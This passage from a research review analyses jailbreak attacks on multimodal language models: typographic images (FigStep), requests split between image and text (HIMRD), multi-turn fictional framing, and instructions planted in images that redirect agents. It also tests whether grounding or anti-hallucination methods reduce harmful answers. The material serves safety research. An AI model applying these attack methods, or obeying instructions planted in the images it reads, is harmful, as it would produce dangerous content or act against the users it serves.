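| TeCoA | 98.4 | 30.3 | 14 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 13 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

TeCoA is another way of fine-tuning CLIP adversarially. Both TeCoA and FARE removed most of the extra harm that the optimised image caused, but the model still gave harmful answers to about as many requests as it did with a clean picture. The encoder's training included no harmful requests or refusals, so at best it returns LLaVA-1.5 to its usual behaviour, which was to answer about a third of these requests.

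This explanation doesn't account for why AdPO's encoder did better even on clean images. With only 40 requests, the difference could be partly luck, and Liu, Gui and colleagues warn that their test may overestimate how well the defences work.

Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern with a defence that cleans the image and leaves the model unchanged. It adds random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then uses an image-generating model to restore a natural-looking picture. Their strongest adversarial images had raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.8% to about 66%. Cleaning with a moderate amount of noise brought the share down to between 33% and 37%, close to the original figure but no better. They add that an attacker who knew about the cleaning step might get around it.

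Some harmful requests need no pixel-level manipulation. HADES, an attack that Malik and colleagues also tested, combines written harmful words with a generated picture of something harmful. A robust encoder should represent both accurately, because both are really in the image. The attack still succeeded 48% of the time with the larger robust encoder and 45% with the smaller one, compared with 62% for CLIP. The larger encoder also made the model much worse at reading text in images, which may explain part of the improvement.

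SafeMLLM has the opposite gap. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests under attack, but it leaves the encoder unchanged, and all its adversarial examples involve harmful requests. Nothing in its training would stop an optimised image from making the model misdescribe a medical scan or a road sign when a user asks an innocent question, and Yin, Cao and colleagues did not test for this.

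## Harmful requests in text, in pictures of text, and split between the two

In many attacks on multimodal models, the attacker only has to choose how to word a request and where to put it, without optimising pixels or having access to the model's weights. The harmful meaning can be in the text, in words shown in an image, in what an image depicts, or in a combination of parts that each look harmless, and it can build up over several messages. Reading an image accurately can help a model recover a hidden request, but also recognise that the request is harmful. It does not protect against a request made entirely in text.

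### Requests that sit wholly in the text

A multimodal model contains a language model and can inherit its weaknesses. Text jailbreaks disguise a harmful request without changing its meaning, for example by embedding it in a role-play or replacing the most obvious words with indirect ones. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests like those in its training data. A disguised request may look different from all of them and still be clear enough for the model to answer.

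In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well such jailbreaks carry over to multimodal models. They turned 2,000 harmful requests into almost 90,000 jailbreak prompts using existing attacks on eight language models, and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They paired each prompt with four images: a blank one, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture related to the request. They then gave all 20,000 combinations to ten open multimodal models.

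The choice of image hardly affected the attack success rate, which averaged 54% across the ten models with an ordinary photograph, 57% with noise or a blank image, and 58% with the related picture. (These averages come from the results for each model; the paper's text gives a lower overall figure of 50.5%.) Better visual grounding can do little here because the image contains nothing the model needs. Every test included an image, so the result is compatible with the earlier evidence that the mere presence of an image can change how often a model refuses.

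The jailbreaks also worked about as well on a multimodal model as on its underlying language model. The language model Zephyr, which was not used to select the prompts, gave harmful responses to 75% of them without an image. OmniLMM-12B, which is built on Zephyr, did so for 73% to 77% of them with an image.

Luo and colleagues also ran 8,000 attacks that put the request in the image, and no method succeeded more than 30% of the time on any model. They conclude that text attacks are more effective, but their comparison favours text because they picked the strongest 5,000 of 90,000 text prompts and made no such selection among the image attacks.

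Visual tuning often weakens refusals of written requests, and it may also change how much weight a model gives to particular words. In *PolyJailbreak*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful responses to harmful requests without images more often than Vicuna did (45% against 36.5%). Both models' refusals seemed to depend heavily on telltale words such as "exploit", and LLaVA gave these words less attention weight. Attention weights are only a rough guide to the reasons for a model's behavior, but a reliance on telltale words would explain why rewording a request works so well.

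### Requests shown as words in an image

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) moved harmful requests out of the text and into typographic images, written in plain black letters on a white background. An innocuous text instruction referred the model to the image. The paper tested six open models on 500 questions about ten forbidden topics. People read the answers, and an attack counted as successful if any of five attempts produced a harmful one.

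| Attack success rate | Request as plain text | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

CogVLM's 8.2% makes it look safer than it was. It often misunderstood a plain text question and replied that the image didn't mention the subject, rather than refusing to answer. The clearest result is for the MiniGPT-4 model built on Llama-2, which had much stronger safety training. Three of the ten topics concern professional advice, such as medical questions, which this model often answered anyway. On the other seven, its rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9%.

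Llama-2 had learned to refuse these requests as text. The same words in an image reach the language model as image vectors, which its safety training never covered. Gong and colleagues plotted the internal representations of harmful and harmless questions in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The two kinds formed separate groups when presented as text but overlapped when presented as typographic images. The models could read the words well enough to answer but did not represent harmful questions distinctly enough to refuse them.

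The attack's success depended on how the accompanying text framed the task as well as on where the words appeared. On a subset of 50 questions, the researchers gave three models the same words entirely as text, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 30% on MiniGPT-4 and 0% on CogVLM. With the words in the image, it succeeded 92%, 90% and 82% of the time. But when the image showed the original question and the text simply asked for an answer, the rates dropped to 0%, 26% and 4%.

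FigStep's success also depends on how well the model reads. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B had the lowest FigStep rate in the table partly because many of its answers were meaningless or hallucinated. When Gong and colleagues tried two other versions of the images, the rate by an automatic judge's count fell from 72% to 68% and 64% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and from 72% to 46% and 22% on MiniGPT-4. They attribute the difference between the models to how well each recognises what is in an image. Poor reading gives a model some protection, which grounding training could remove by improving its reading.

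A model's ability to read text in images can also hinder an attacker. Wang and colleagues kept the harmful request in the text and added either a blank image or an image of text that repeated or paraphrased the request.

| Attack success rate | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.0% | 24.3% |
| Text and blank image | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| Text and typographic image | 76.5% | 3.5% |

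The words in the image made LLaVA comply more often and Llama 3.2 Vision refuse more often. A blank image changed each model's behavior in the same direction, but by less. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two models differ in many ways, including that the developers of Llama 3.2 Vision froze the language model's weights when they added vision. But a model's ability to read an image does not by itself determine whether the words in it will make the model comply or refuse more often.

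*FigStep* also reports tests on two closed models using 50 questions, in which the attack raised the success rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. OpenAI had said it used a tool to detect harmful text in images sent to GPT-4V. A variant that split the telltale words among several images got past this protection more often, with success rates of 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o.

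### Pictures matched to the request

An image can also show the subject of a request. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,680 questions in 13 categories, each in four forms. One form is the question as plain text. In the other three, the text refers vaguely to an image, which contains a generated picture of the subject, the key phrase in writing, or both.

Their averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B hide a large difference between categories. Five of the 13 categories concern political lobbying, government decisions, or legal, financial and health advice, and the model answered most of these questions in any form. Averaging the other eight separately shows the attack's effect more clearly.

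| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | All 13 categories | Five on politics and advice | Other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.0% | 88.4% | 11.4% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 92.2% | 16.1% |
| Words in an image | 71.5% | 97.6% | 55.2% |
| Picture and words | 72.1% | 98.6% | 55.6% |

In the eight categories that include crime, hate speech and physical harm, attacks that showed words in an image succeeded almost five times as often as attacks in plain text. A generated picture without the words raised the success rate by less than five percentage points, and adding a generated picture to the words made almost no difference.

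A picture may work less well than text because it makes the request harder for the model to understand, as well as harder for its safety training to catch. Malware is hard to draw, and the success rate for malware questions fell from 26.3% with text to 20.5% with a generated picture. If LLaVA couldn't tell what the picture stood for, it couldn't give useful help. Better visual grounding would remove this obstacle and could make the attack more effective, unless recognising the subject also triggered a refusal.

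Liu and colleagues explain the attack differently. In a preliminary test, they paired each of 300 harmful questions with either a relevant picture from the web or an irrelevant one. With irrelevant pictures, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the questions about illegal activity and 2.3% of those involving hate speech. The rates were much higher with relevant pictures. The researchers suggest that a relevant picture activates the part of the model that links vision to language, which had no safety training, whereas with an irrelevant picture the language model determines the answer.

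Later evidence fits this explanation poorly. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that a blank image weakened LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals almost as much as a meaningful picture did, and in *JailBreakV* a related picture raised the success rate by at most a few points. Those experiments used different requests, so the picture's relevance may still matter for some kinds of question, but it clearly doesn't take a relevant picture to weaken a model's refusals.

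The kind of image that models refuse more often has also changed in newer models. In the 2026 tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, models refused more often when an image contained a written harmful request than when it showed the harmful subject. Developers seem to have made more progress on typographic images than on pictures, so better picture recognition has more room to help.

### Requests split between image and text

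A request can be harmful even if the image and the text are each harmless. The photograph of a colleague's desk is an example: neither a picture of a laptop with a note on it nor a question about reading email is alarming without the other. An attacker can create the same situation deliberately. If h is 1 for an input that a judge considers harmful and 0 otherwise, the attacker wants:

h(image part) = 0, h(text part) = 0, h(image and text together) = 1

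If a harmful request is split between an image and text, a filter that checks each separately will pass both. Splitting requests is older than multimodal models. Chen and colleagues describe attacks on text models that divide harmful content into pieces, none of which triggers a filter, and rely on the model to reassemble them.

The multimodal model itself receives both parts, so it could in principle refuse the combination. One difficulty is that a model largely settles whether it will refuse when it writes its first words, but it may only piece the request together while writing the answer.

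Ma, Jia and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of attack in *Heuristic-Induced Multimodal Risk Distribution Jailbreak Attack for Multimodal Large Language Models*, calling their method HIMRD. Another language model splits the request between the image and the text. The method then rewords the text in two stages, with up to five attempts in each. The first stage helps the target model understand the combined request, and the second makes it more likely to comply.

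They used 350 questions from the seven most severe categories in the *FigStep* set. Averaged over seven open models, HIMRD succeeded 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.6% for FigStep. On 70 of the questions, it succeeded 44.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 64.3% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 95.7% on Qwen-VL-Max, an average of 68.1%. FigStep averaged 48.1% on these three closed models and the MM-SafetyBench method 38.6%. (The paper's table swaps those two averages.)

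To check that the parts looked harmless, Ma and colleagues gave each one separately to GLM-4V-9B, one of the open models. It refused none of the text parts and 0.2% of the image parts, compared with 30% of FigStep's images.

Splitting the request did not always help by itself. Before any rewording, HIMRD succeeded 86.3% of the time on GLM-4V-9B, compared with 63.1% for FigStep. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with 66.0% for FigStep, so much of its advantage on that model came from the repeated attempts.

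The first rewording stage, meant only to improve the model's understanding, raised the success rate on LLaVA from 62.6% to 73.7%, and the second raised it to 82.3%. LLaVA had evidently failed to answer some of the combined requests because it didn't understand them. Grounding training that helps a model connect the text to the image could also raise the success rate.

Understanding the combination didn't reliably lead the model to refuse, although it should also make refusing easier. When Ma and colleagues plotted GLM-4V-9B's internal representations, the divided requests started out close to harmless inputs. With the final wording, they had moved toward harmful inputs, but the model still complied with 94.3% of the requests. That wording also pressed the model to comply, so the plot doesn't show how better understanding would affect refusals without that pressure.

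### Requests spread over several turns

Instead of dividing a request between image and text, an attacker can spread it over a conversation. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, describe the general pattern in text models: the attacker begins with a harmless question, and each later message looks legitimate but moves a little closer to the forbidden subject. The model's next answer depends on everything before it:

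p(answer | image, current message, earlier messages and answers)

A model's earlier answers can make a harmful answer more likely. For example, if the model has already accepted a fictional setting, a request for more detail looks like a continuation of the story. In the proof by Wolf and colleagues, every sentence of a prompt can shift the odds toward a model's ill-behaved component, so a long conversation provides more opportunities to shift them.

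*Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-turn attack with images from MM-SafetyBench. The first turn asks a harmless question about the image, the second sets up a fictional scenario, and the third makes the harmful request. By the third turn, the attack succeeded 91.5% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, 82.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77.3% on GPT-4o. The researchers' own versions of two single-turn attacks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, succeeded 19.8% and 12.3% of the time on GPT-4o.

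The attack used a fictional setting as well as several turns, and Das and colleagues did not test the same fiction in a single message, so the number of turns may not explain the difference. Success rates rose from the second turn to the third in every model, but the third turn also asked for something more harmful. A response counted as harmful if either of two judge models gave it at least 4 out of 5, which makes it easier for an attack to count as successful. Another attack on multimodal models, SI-Attack, had already reached a 68.6% success rate on GPT-4o, according to the paper that introduced it.

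Wang and colleagues have evidence that a long conversation does not always make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They placed an invented earlier conversation before harmful text requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The requests succeeded 45% of the time with no earlier conversation, 21% after a harmless one and 39% after a malicious one. Vicuna showed the same pattern. The content of the earlier turns seems to matter more than their number. These results are compatible with those of Das and colleagues, because the invented conversations did not lead the model step by step toward the request.

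In the first turn of such an attack, grounding could lead the model to describe the image accurately, including any harmful words written in it. Those words would then be in the conversation as ordinary text, where safety training is usually strongest. This might prompt the model to refuse later, but it might also give the attacker a clear statement to refer back to.

### Instructions planted by someone else

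Gong and colleagues distinguish FigStep from attacks in which a third party plants an instruction in an image. FigStep's text prompt asks the model to do what the image shows, so the text and image work together. A planted instruction instead competes with the user's request, which they call a "power struggle".

Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection because a planted instruction can look harmless. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with an agent, a model that can take actions such as placing orders. The user asks it to add 20 apples to a shopping cart, and an attacker makes it add 10 bananas instead. Buying bananas is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse on those grounds. It has to distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's, but Jain and colleagues note that models trained to follow instructions often treat the contents of an image as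 authoritative.

When the model is an agent, one planted instruction can influence many later steps, because the agent may store what it has read, look up further material and use several tools. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single altered image jailbroke a large number of agents that shared the same weakness. Many of their examples use optimised images, which hide the instruction from people. Visible words need no optimisation, and they may also go unnoticed if nobody is watching the agent browse the web.

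A model must read the text in an image accurately to respond well, but accurate reading is not enough. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a poster that includes a line telling AI systems to recommend a particular shop. A well-grounded model could report the line or obey it. Training on grounding pairs rewards correct statements about an image, including its text. Unless some of the pairs contain planted instructions, the model gets no practice in distinguishing text it should report from text it should follow.

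### Text and image attacks on closed models

Wang and colleagues compared ten existing attacks, five that use only text and five that also use images, on 400 harmful requests. They also tested their own attack, PolyJailbreak, which adjusts the text and image together over as many as 15 attempts. The table shows attack success rates for some of these methods on one open model and four closed ones.

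| Attack | Uses | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCite | Text | 71.8% | 68.0% | 75.5% | 58.8% | 29.8% |
| FlipAttack | Text | 13.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| FigStep | Text and image | 76.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Text and image | 76.3% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| PolyJailbreak | Text and image | 98.5% | 97.5% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 34.5% |

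On the four closed models, the five text attacks succeeded 45% of the time on average and the five earlier image attacks only 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to better safety training against harmful images and to the earlier methods' poor use of the interplay between disguised text and images. They did not test either explanation, and outside researchers can't easily separate the effects of training from those of filters in a closed model. Developers may also have prepared specifically for FigStep, which had been public since 2023.

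FigStep's reported success rate on GPT-4o is 48% in its original paper, 18.6% in the tests by Ma and colleagues and 3% here, but differences in testing could account for much of this apparent decline. The tests used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. Even on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose weights don't change, reported rates for the same attack range from 8% in *JailBreakV* to 84% in *FigStep*.

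Images still contributed to the strongest attack. Across eight models, the average success rate was 8.9% for the original requests, 21.1% when PolyJailbreak adjusted only the image, 58.6% when it adjusted only the text and 83.3% when it adjusted both. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adjusting either the text or the image alone reached about 25%, while adjusting both reached 97.3%. Text alone can probably do better than this, because PolyJailbreak designed its text to accompany an image. FlipAttack, which used no image, reached 96.5% on the same model.

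The 2026 results from Das and colleagues partly agree with these findings. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench again did poorly on GPT-4o in a single turn, while their own multi-turn attack with images did well. They didn't compare it with any text-only attack, and the models they tested are no newer than those in *PolyJailbreak*, so their study doesn't show whether current closed models are still easier to attack through text.

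FlipAttack scrambles a request in a way that a capable model can undo. It often failed on smaller open models because they misread the scrambled text, much as models that read images poorly fail to follow FigStep. GPT-4.1 can both unscramble text and read large printed letters, so reading ability can't explain why FlipAttack succeeded on it 90.5% of the time and FigStep only 2.3%. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4.1's training or filters had covered requests written in images but not scrambled text.

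## Experiments on whether better grounding reduces harmful responses

Researchers could measure how grounding affects safety by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after training it on grounding pairs alone. Most available experiments are less direct because they either mix in safety training or improve accuracy by another method.

In Blind Preference Optimization, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on safety pairs alone, on safety pairs combined with pairs meant to make the model use the image, and on the image-use pairs alone.

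### Harmful conversations with pictures added

Li and colleagues built their dataset from 44,849 samples of text conversations published by the AI company Anthropic, in which people chose the better of two replies from an assistant. Software picked out the people, places and things in each request and looked up pictures of them on Wikipedia, or through Google when that failed. Another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, then reworded the request so that the text no longer named what the picture showed. For example, a question about cooking with tomatoes and eggs became a question about the food in the image. Qwen-VL-Chat also screened out poor results, which left 5,392 requests for training and 275 for testing.

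Each request kept its original pair of replies and the human choice between them, so no new judgements were needed. However, the people who chose never saw an image. The reply they preferred is usually the less harmful one, and it need not mention anything in the image.

Li and colleagues then compared LLaVA-1.5's responses to the original text requests and to the versions with pictures. The model had no safety training on images, but it handled some of the picture versions safely. They call this modality co-defence and suggest that training on images brings a picture of drugs close to the word "drugs" in the model's internal representation.

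In their other observation, modality cheating, the model reacted to suspicious wording and ignored the harmless picture of the suitcase. This weakens the case for co-defence. If a question about crossing the border was enough to make the model treat a suitcase as dangerous, the same wording may explain its safe response to the drugs.

### What the blind pairs contributed

Blind Preference Optimization tries to break this dependence on wording. Before training, the model answers each request without its image, and this blind response becomes a second rejected example alongside the reply that people rejected. To keep the formula short, let

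Δ(r) = η log [π_θ(r | I, q) / π₀(r | I, q)]

measure how much more likely training has made a response r. The loss is then:

L = − Σ [ log σ(Δ(r_w) − Δ(r_l)) + log σ(Δ(r_w) − Δ(r_b)) ]

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss for a safety pair. The second compares the same preferred reply, r_w, with the blind response, r_b, which the model wrote without the image. The loss uses the probability of r_b with the image present, so training discourages the model from giving its blind answer when it has the image.

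GPT-4V judged the responses to the 275 test requests.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Safety rate | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6145 | 169 |
| Safety pairs | 0.8218 | 226 |
| Safety pairs and blind pairs | 0.8909 | 245 |
| Blind pairs alone | 0.6109 | 168 |

Blind pairs alone changed the total by one response, so they had no measurable effect. Yet even these pairs were more relevant to safety than ordinary grounding pairs, because they combined harmful requests with replies that people had preferred as less harmful. Li and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of variety in the blind responses. Another possible reason is that the second term of the loss penalises every blind response, whether it is harmful, a refusal or a remark that there is no picture.

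Adding blind pairs to safety pairs produced 19 more safe responses. If the two results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained the model several times and reported the median result, so the gain is probably real.

It is less clear that the gain came from better grounding. LLaVA-1.5 wrote the blind responses itself, whereas the replies that people rejected came from a different assistant. Penalising a model's own likely responses tends to change its behaviour more, which Li and colleagues mention as a reason for the method's success on other benchmarks. Adding a second rejected response that the model wrote while seeing the image would have distinguished between the two explanations. Li and colleagues also didn't report a hallucination score for the trained models or repeat the suitcase test, so it is uncertain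 how much, if at all, the blind pairs improved visual grounding.

### Safer with text, slightly less safe with written images

The results on MM-SafetyBench also cast doubt on the intended explanation. The table gives attack success rates.

| Input | Before training | Safety pairs | Safety and blind pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 77.1% | 75.6% | 58.0% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 45.2% | 42.5% |
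| Words in an image | 71.5% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| Picture and words | 72.1% | 62.0% | 63.0% |

The comparison between the two trained models is the most reliable, because the untrained model's baseline figures may come from different set-ups. Its figures for images match the original MM-SafetyBench paper, but its text-only figure is far above the 41.0% in that paper.

Blind pairs helped most when there was no image, so closer attention to images can't explain that improvement. The blind responses were the model's own answers to text, so penalising them probably changed how it answers text. For fraud, the text-only rate fell from 74.0% with safety pairs to 8.4% with both kinds of pair, while the rate for the same requests written in an image rose from 48.1% to 55.2%.

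LLaVA-1.5 answers prompts in most of the five categories on politics and professional advice, whatever their form. With those five categories left out, adding blind pairs lowered the average for generated pictures from 16.5% to 11.1% but raised it for words in an image from 37.6% to 42.2%. Both changes are small. The drop is consistent with the model having learned to associate dangerous pictures with refusing, while the rise suggests that a model that relies more on an image may also follow the words in it more readily.

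On HarmEval, another set of harmful requests, adding blind pairs cut the rate of unsafe responses from 28.3% to 7.6%. The combination of pairs works as safety training, but neither benchmark counted refusals of harmless requests, the failure illustrated by the suitcase example.

### Decoding methods that reduced jailbreaks

Jin and colleagues found a much larger benefit from reducing hallucination, without using safety pairs. They tested two methods that alter decoding, the step in which a model picks each token, without changing the model's weights.

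One of these, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on both a clear image and a noisy copy, and scores each possible next token as follows:

score = (1 + α) · logit(clear image) − α · logit(noisy image)

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. The strength of the correction is set by α. Suppose "bear" scores 2.0 with the clear image and 0.5 with the noisy one, while "man" scores 1.8 and 1.7. With α at 1, the corrected scores are 3.5 for "bear" and 1.9 for "man". VCD uses the same contrast between clear and noisy images as Pi and colleagues, but applies it while the model is answering instead of during training.

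The other method, OPERA, compares several possible continuations and penalises those in which the model's attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens, a pattern that often precedes hallucinations. It can also go back and choose a different token.

Jin and colleagues compared both with AdaShield, a defence that adds a written safety instruction to the prompt. They used two attacks, FigStep and MML. MML links disguised content in an image to instructions in the text.

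| Attack success rate | No defence | OPERA | VCD | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, FigStep | 82.2% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MML | 86.4% | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| MiniGPT-4, FigStep | 74.8% | 27.4% | 25.2% | 23.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, MML | 85.4% | 45.0% | 41.8% | 31.6% |

The hallucination methods did nearly as well as the safety instruction at reducing harmful responses in most cases. The safety instruction, AdaShield, also helped with hallucination. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on HallusionBench, a test that uses visual illusions and misleading questions, from 19.6% to 30.2%, compared with 35.6% for VCD, one of the hallucination methods.

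The paper reports attack success but not refusal rates. FigStep works only if the model reads a list in the image and fills it in, so a decoding method that disrupted this would lower the success rate even if the model never refused. Jin and colleagues show an example in which a method for reducing hallucination turned a successful jailbreak into a refusal, but one example doesn't show how often this happened. The two models date from 2023, and neither received any preference training in these tests.

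The paper calls its benchmark of harmful requests SafeBench but cites a platform for testing self-driving cars. The question set that accompanies FigStep is also called SafeBench, so the paper probably used that set and cited the wrong source.

### A shared mechanism in theory

Jin and colleagues explain their results by arguing that hallucinations and jailbreaks arise from the same process. They represent a jailbreak as a search for an input that makes a chosen harmful response likely. For hallucination, they use a loss based on attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others:

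L_hallucination = Σ [ − log A_target + λ · Σ log A_other ]

A_target is the attention on one chosen position, and A_other is the attention on each remaining position. Minimising the loss concentrates attention on the chosen position. According to one proposition, this loss and the jailbreak loss converge to the same limit. According to another, their gradients point in similar directions.

The first proposition assumes that λ is close to zero, whereas the second assumes that it is large. The first also assumes that attention and probability both become concentrated on a single target, so it presupposes much of the similarity it is meant to prove.

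To test the theory, the researchers minimised both losses on 50 commonsense questions for 80 steps. Both losses fell, as expected when an algorithm minimises them directly. The similarity between their gradients is more informative. It was 0.93 or higher, where 1 means the same direction. But the researchers switched off the image input for these tests, so the results concern how the models handle text. Moving attention to an arbitrary position is also only a stand-in for hallucination, since a model could concentrate on the right part of an image and describe it correctly.

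A simpler reason to expect mixed results is that VCD's formula amplifies whatever difference a clear image makes compared with a blurred one. If seeing a dangerous object clearly makes the model more likely to refuse, VCD strengthens the refusal, but if it mainly helps the model write a useful answer, VCD strengthens the answer.

### Hallucination methods on MultiTrust

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a different result when they tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The model's jailbreak score on MultiTrust-X, an extended version of MultiTrust, fell from 37.4 without VCD to 28.5 with it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores are safer.

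This apparent harm may be an artefact. Elsewhere, the paper lists the unmodified model's scores on the three types of jailbreak as 56.92, 22.41 and 6.25, which average 28.53, exactly the figure for VCD. Either the baseline changed between experiments or the numbers got mixed up. If the baseline was 28.53, VCD made no difference, which still conflicts with the large benefit in Jin and colleagues' tests.

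The same comparison includes RLAIF-V, which is more relevant here because it trains grounding. It aims to reduce hallucination by using feedback from AI models to decide which answers are better. The RLAIF-V version of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 56.4 on jailbreaks, well above either baseline, and its score for protecting private information rose from 26.8 to 64.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods against hallucination are ineffective at reducing safety risks. That conclusion fits the VCD results but not the RLAIF-V results, although two versions of the model with dedicated safety training scored higher on jailbreaks, above 90.

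How the benchmark computes the score helps to interpret the 56.4. In the original MultiTrust, Zhang and colleagues averaged two numbers for each type of jailbreak:

score = ½ · [ (100 − attack success rate) + refusal rate ]

A model that always gave irrelevant answers would score 50, since no attack would succeed and it would never refuse. If MultiTrust-X kept this formula, a score of 56.4 means that the refusal rate exceeded the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points on average, so the RLAIF-V model must have refused some requests. We can't tell from the score whether it refused more often than before or only gave fewer harmful answers.

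### LLaVA-RLHF and the responses that were neither

MultiTrust's results show why the distinction matters. They include LLaVA-RLHF, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be more factual. LLaVA-1.5-13B is the natural comparison because it has the same type of vision encoder and language model. Some responses are neither harmful nor refusals, and their share is what remains after subtracting those two percentages from 100%.

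| Attack | Model | Harmful | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request as a phrase in an image | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.0% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| | LLaVA-RLHF | 54.0% | 1.0% | 45.0% |
| FigStep | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.5% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| | LLaVA-RLHF | 36.0% | 0.5% | 63.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.6% | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| | LLaVA-RLHF | 59.5% | 0.6% | 39.9% |

LLaVA-RLHF gave fewer harmful responses to two of the attacks and more to the third, but it hardly ever refused. On the first attack, it refused less often than LLaVA-1.5-13B. Its lower attack success rates came from off-topic responses, which Zhang and colleagues note were common among the open models. An attacker who reworded the request until the model understood it might reverse much of this reduction.

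Another test gave the models the openings of 80 toxic sentences to complete. Without an image, LLaVA-RLHF declined or gave a warning 39% of the time, compared with 65% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. With an irrelevant image, the rates were 52% for LLaVA-RLHF and 32% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. With an image related to the sentence, they were 29% and 19%. LLaVA-RLHF was therefore more cautious than it was without an image only when the image was irrelevant. But a related image lowered its rate by just 10 percentage points, compared with 46 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which would be encouraging if the training on factuality were the cause.

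Comparing LLaVA-RLHF with LLaVA-1.5-13B shows little about the effect of better grounding, even though only LLaVA-RLHF had training aimed at accuracy. The two models also learned from different data before any human feedback, and LLaVA-RLHF was not clearly the better grounded of the two. It correctly identified the risk in a picture 78% of the time, compared with 90.5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and had lower overall scores for truthfulness.

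### Steering a text model towards the truth

Mahmoud and colleagues found that making a model more truthful can severely weaken its refusals. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model that almost never complied with the harmful requests in the AdvBench and StrongReject benchmarks.

They first trained a very small set of added weights to make the model give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These weights push the model's internal activity in a single direction, with adjustable strength. Reversing the push should make the model more truthful.

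| Strength of steering towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench, attack success | StrongReject, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At a steering strength of 2, the model kept most of its refusals but was hardly more truthful. Its accuracy improved substantially only at strengths that also disrupted its refusals. Two existing methods for making text models more truthful also raised attack success rates, so the trade-off isn't entirely due to this steering method. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would be a useful comparison, since any strong interference might disrupt refusals.

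To find the cause, the researchers switched off the model's attention heads one at a time and compared two effects:

influence = drop in log p(wrong answer) − drop in log p(right answer)

A positive value means the head had been supporting the wrong answer. They repeated the test with harmful requests, replacing right and wrong answers with refusals and harmful responses. They found that some heads supported both wrong answers and refusals, and disabling 20 of these raised the attack success rate. Steering towards truth reduced the influence of the same heads, which would explain why it weakened refusals as well as reducing errors.

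Ordinary training did much less damage. When Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights on harmless commonsense questions, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. With LoRA, which Pi and colleagues also used for their grounding training, it rose to only 2.9%. The researchers then removed from each training step the part that would have altered the features linked to refusing:

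g_new = g − projection of g onto the refusal features

Here g is the gradient. The rate was then 0.6%, and average accuracy across seven ordinary tasks was 75.1%, compared with 76.4% for LoRA alone. If visual grounding and refusals share components in multimodal models, the same correction might let developers improve one without losing the other.

That remains a guess, because these experiments involve no images. Knowing that a popular belief is false is also a different skill from reporting what a picture shows, so a model could improve at either without improving at the other.

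### Relying on the image while declining to answer

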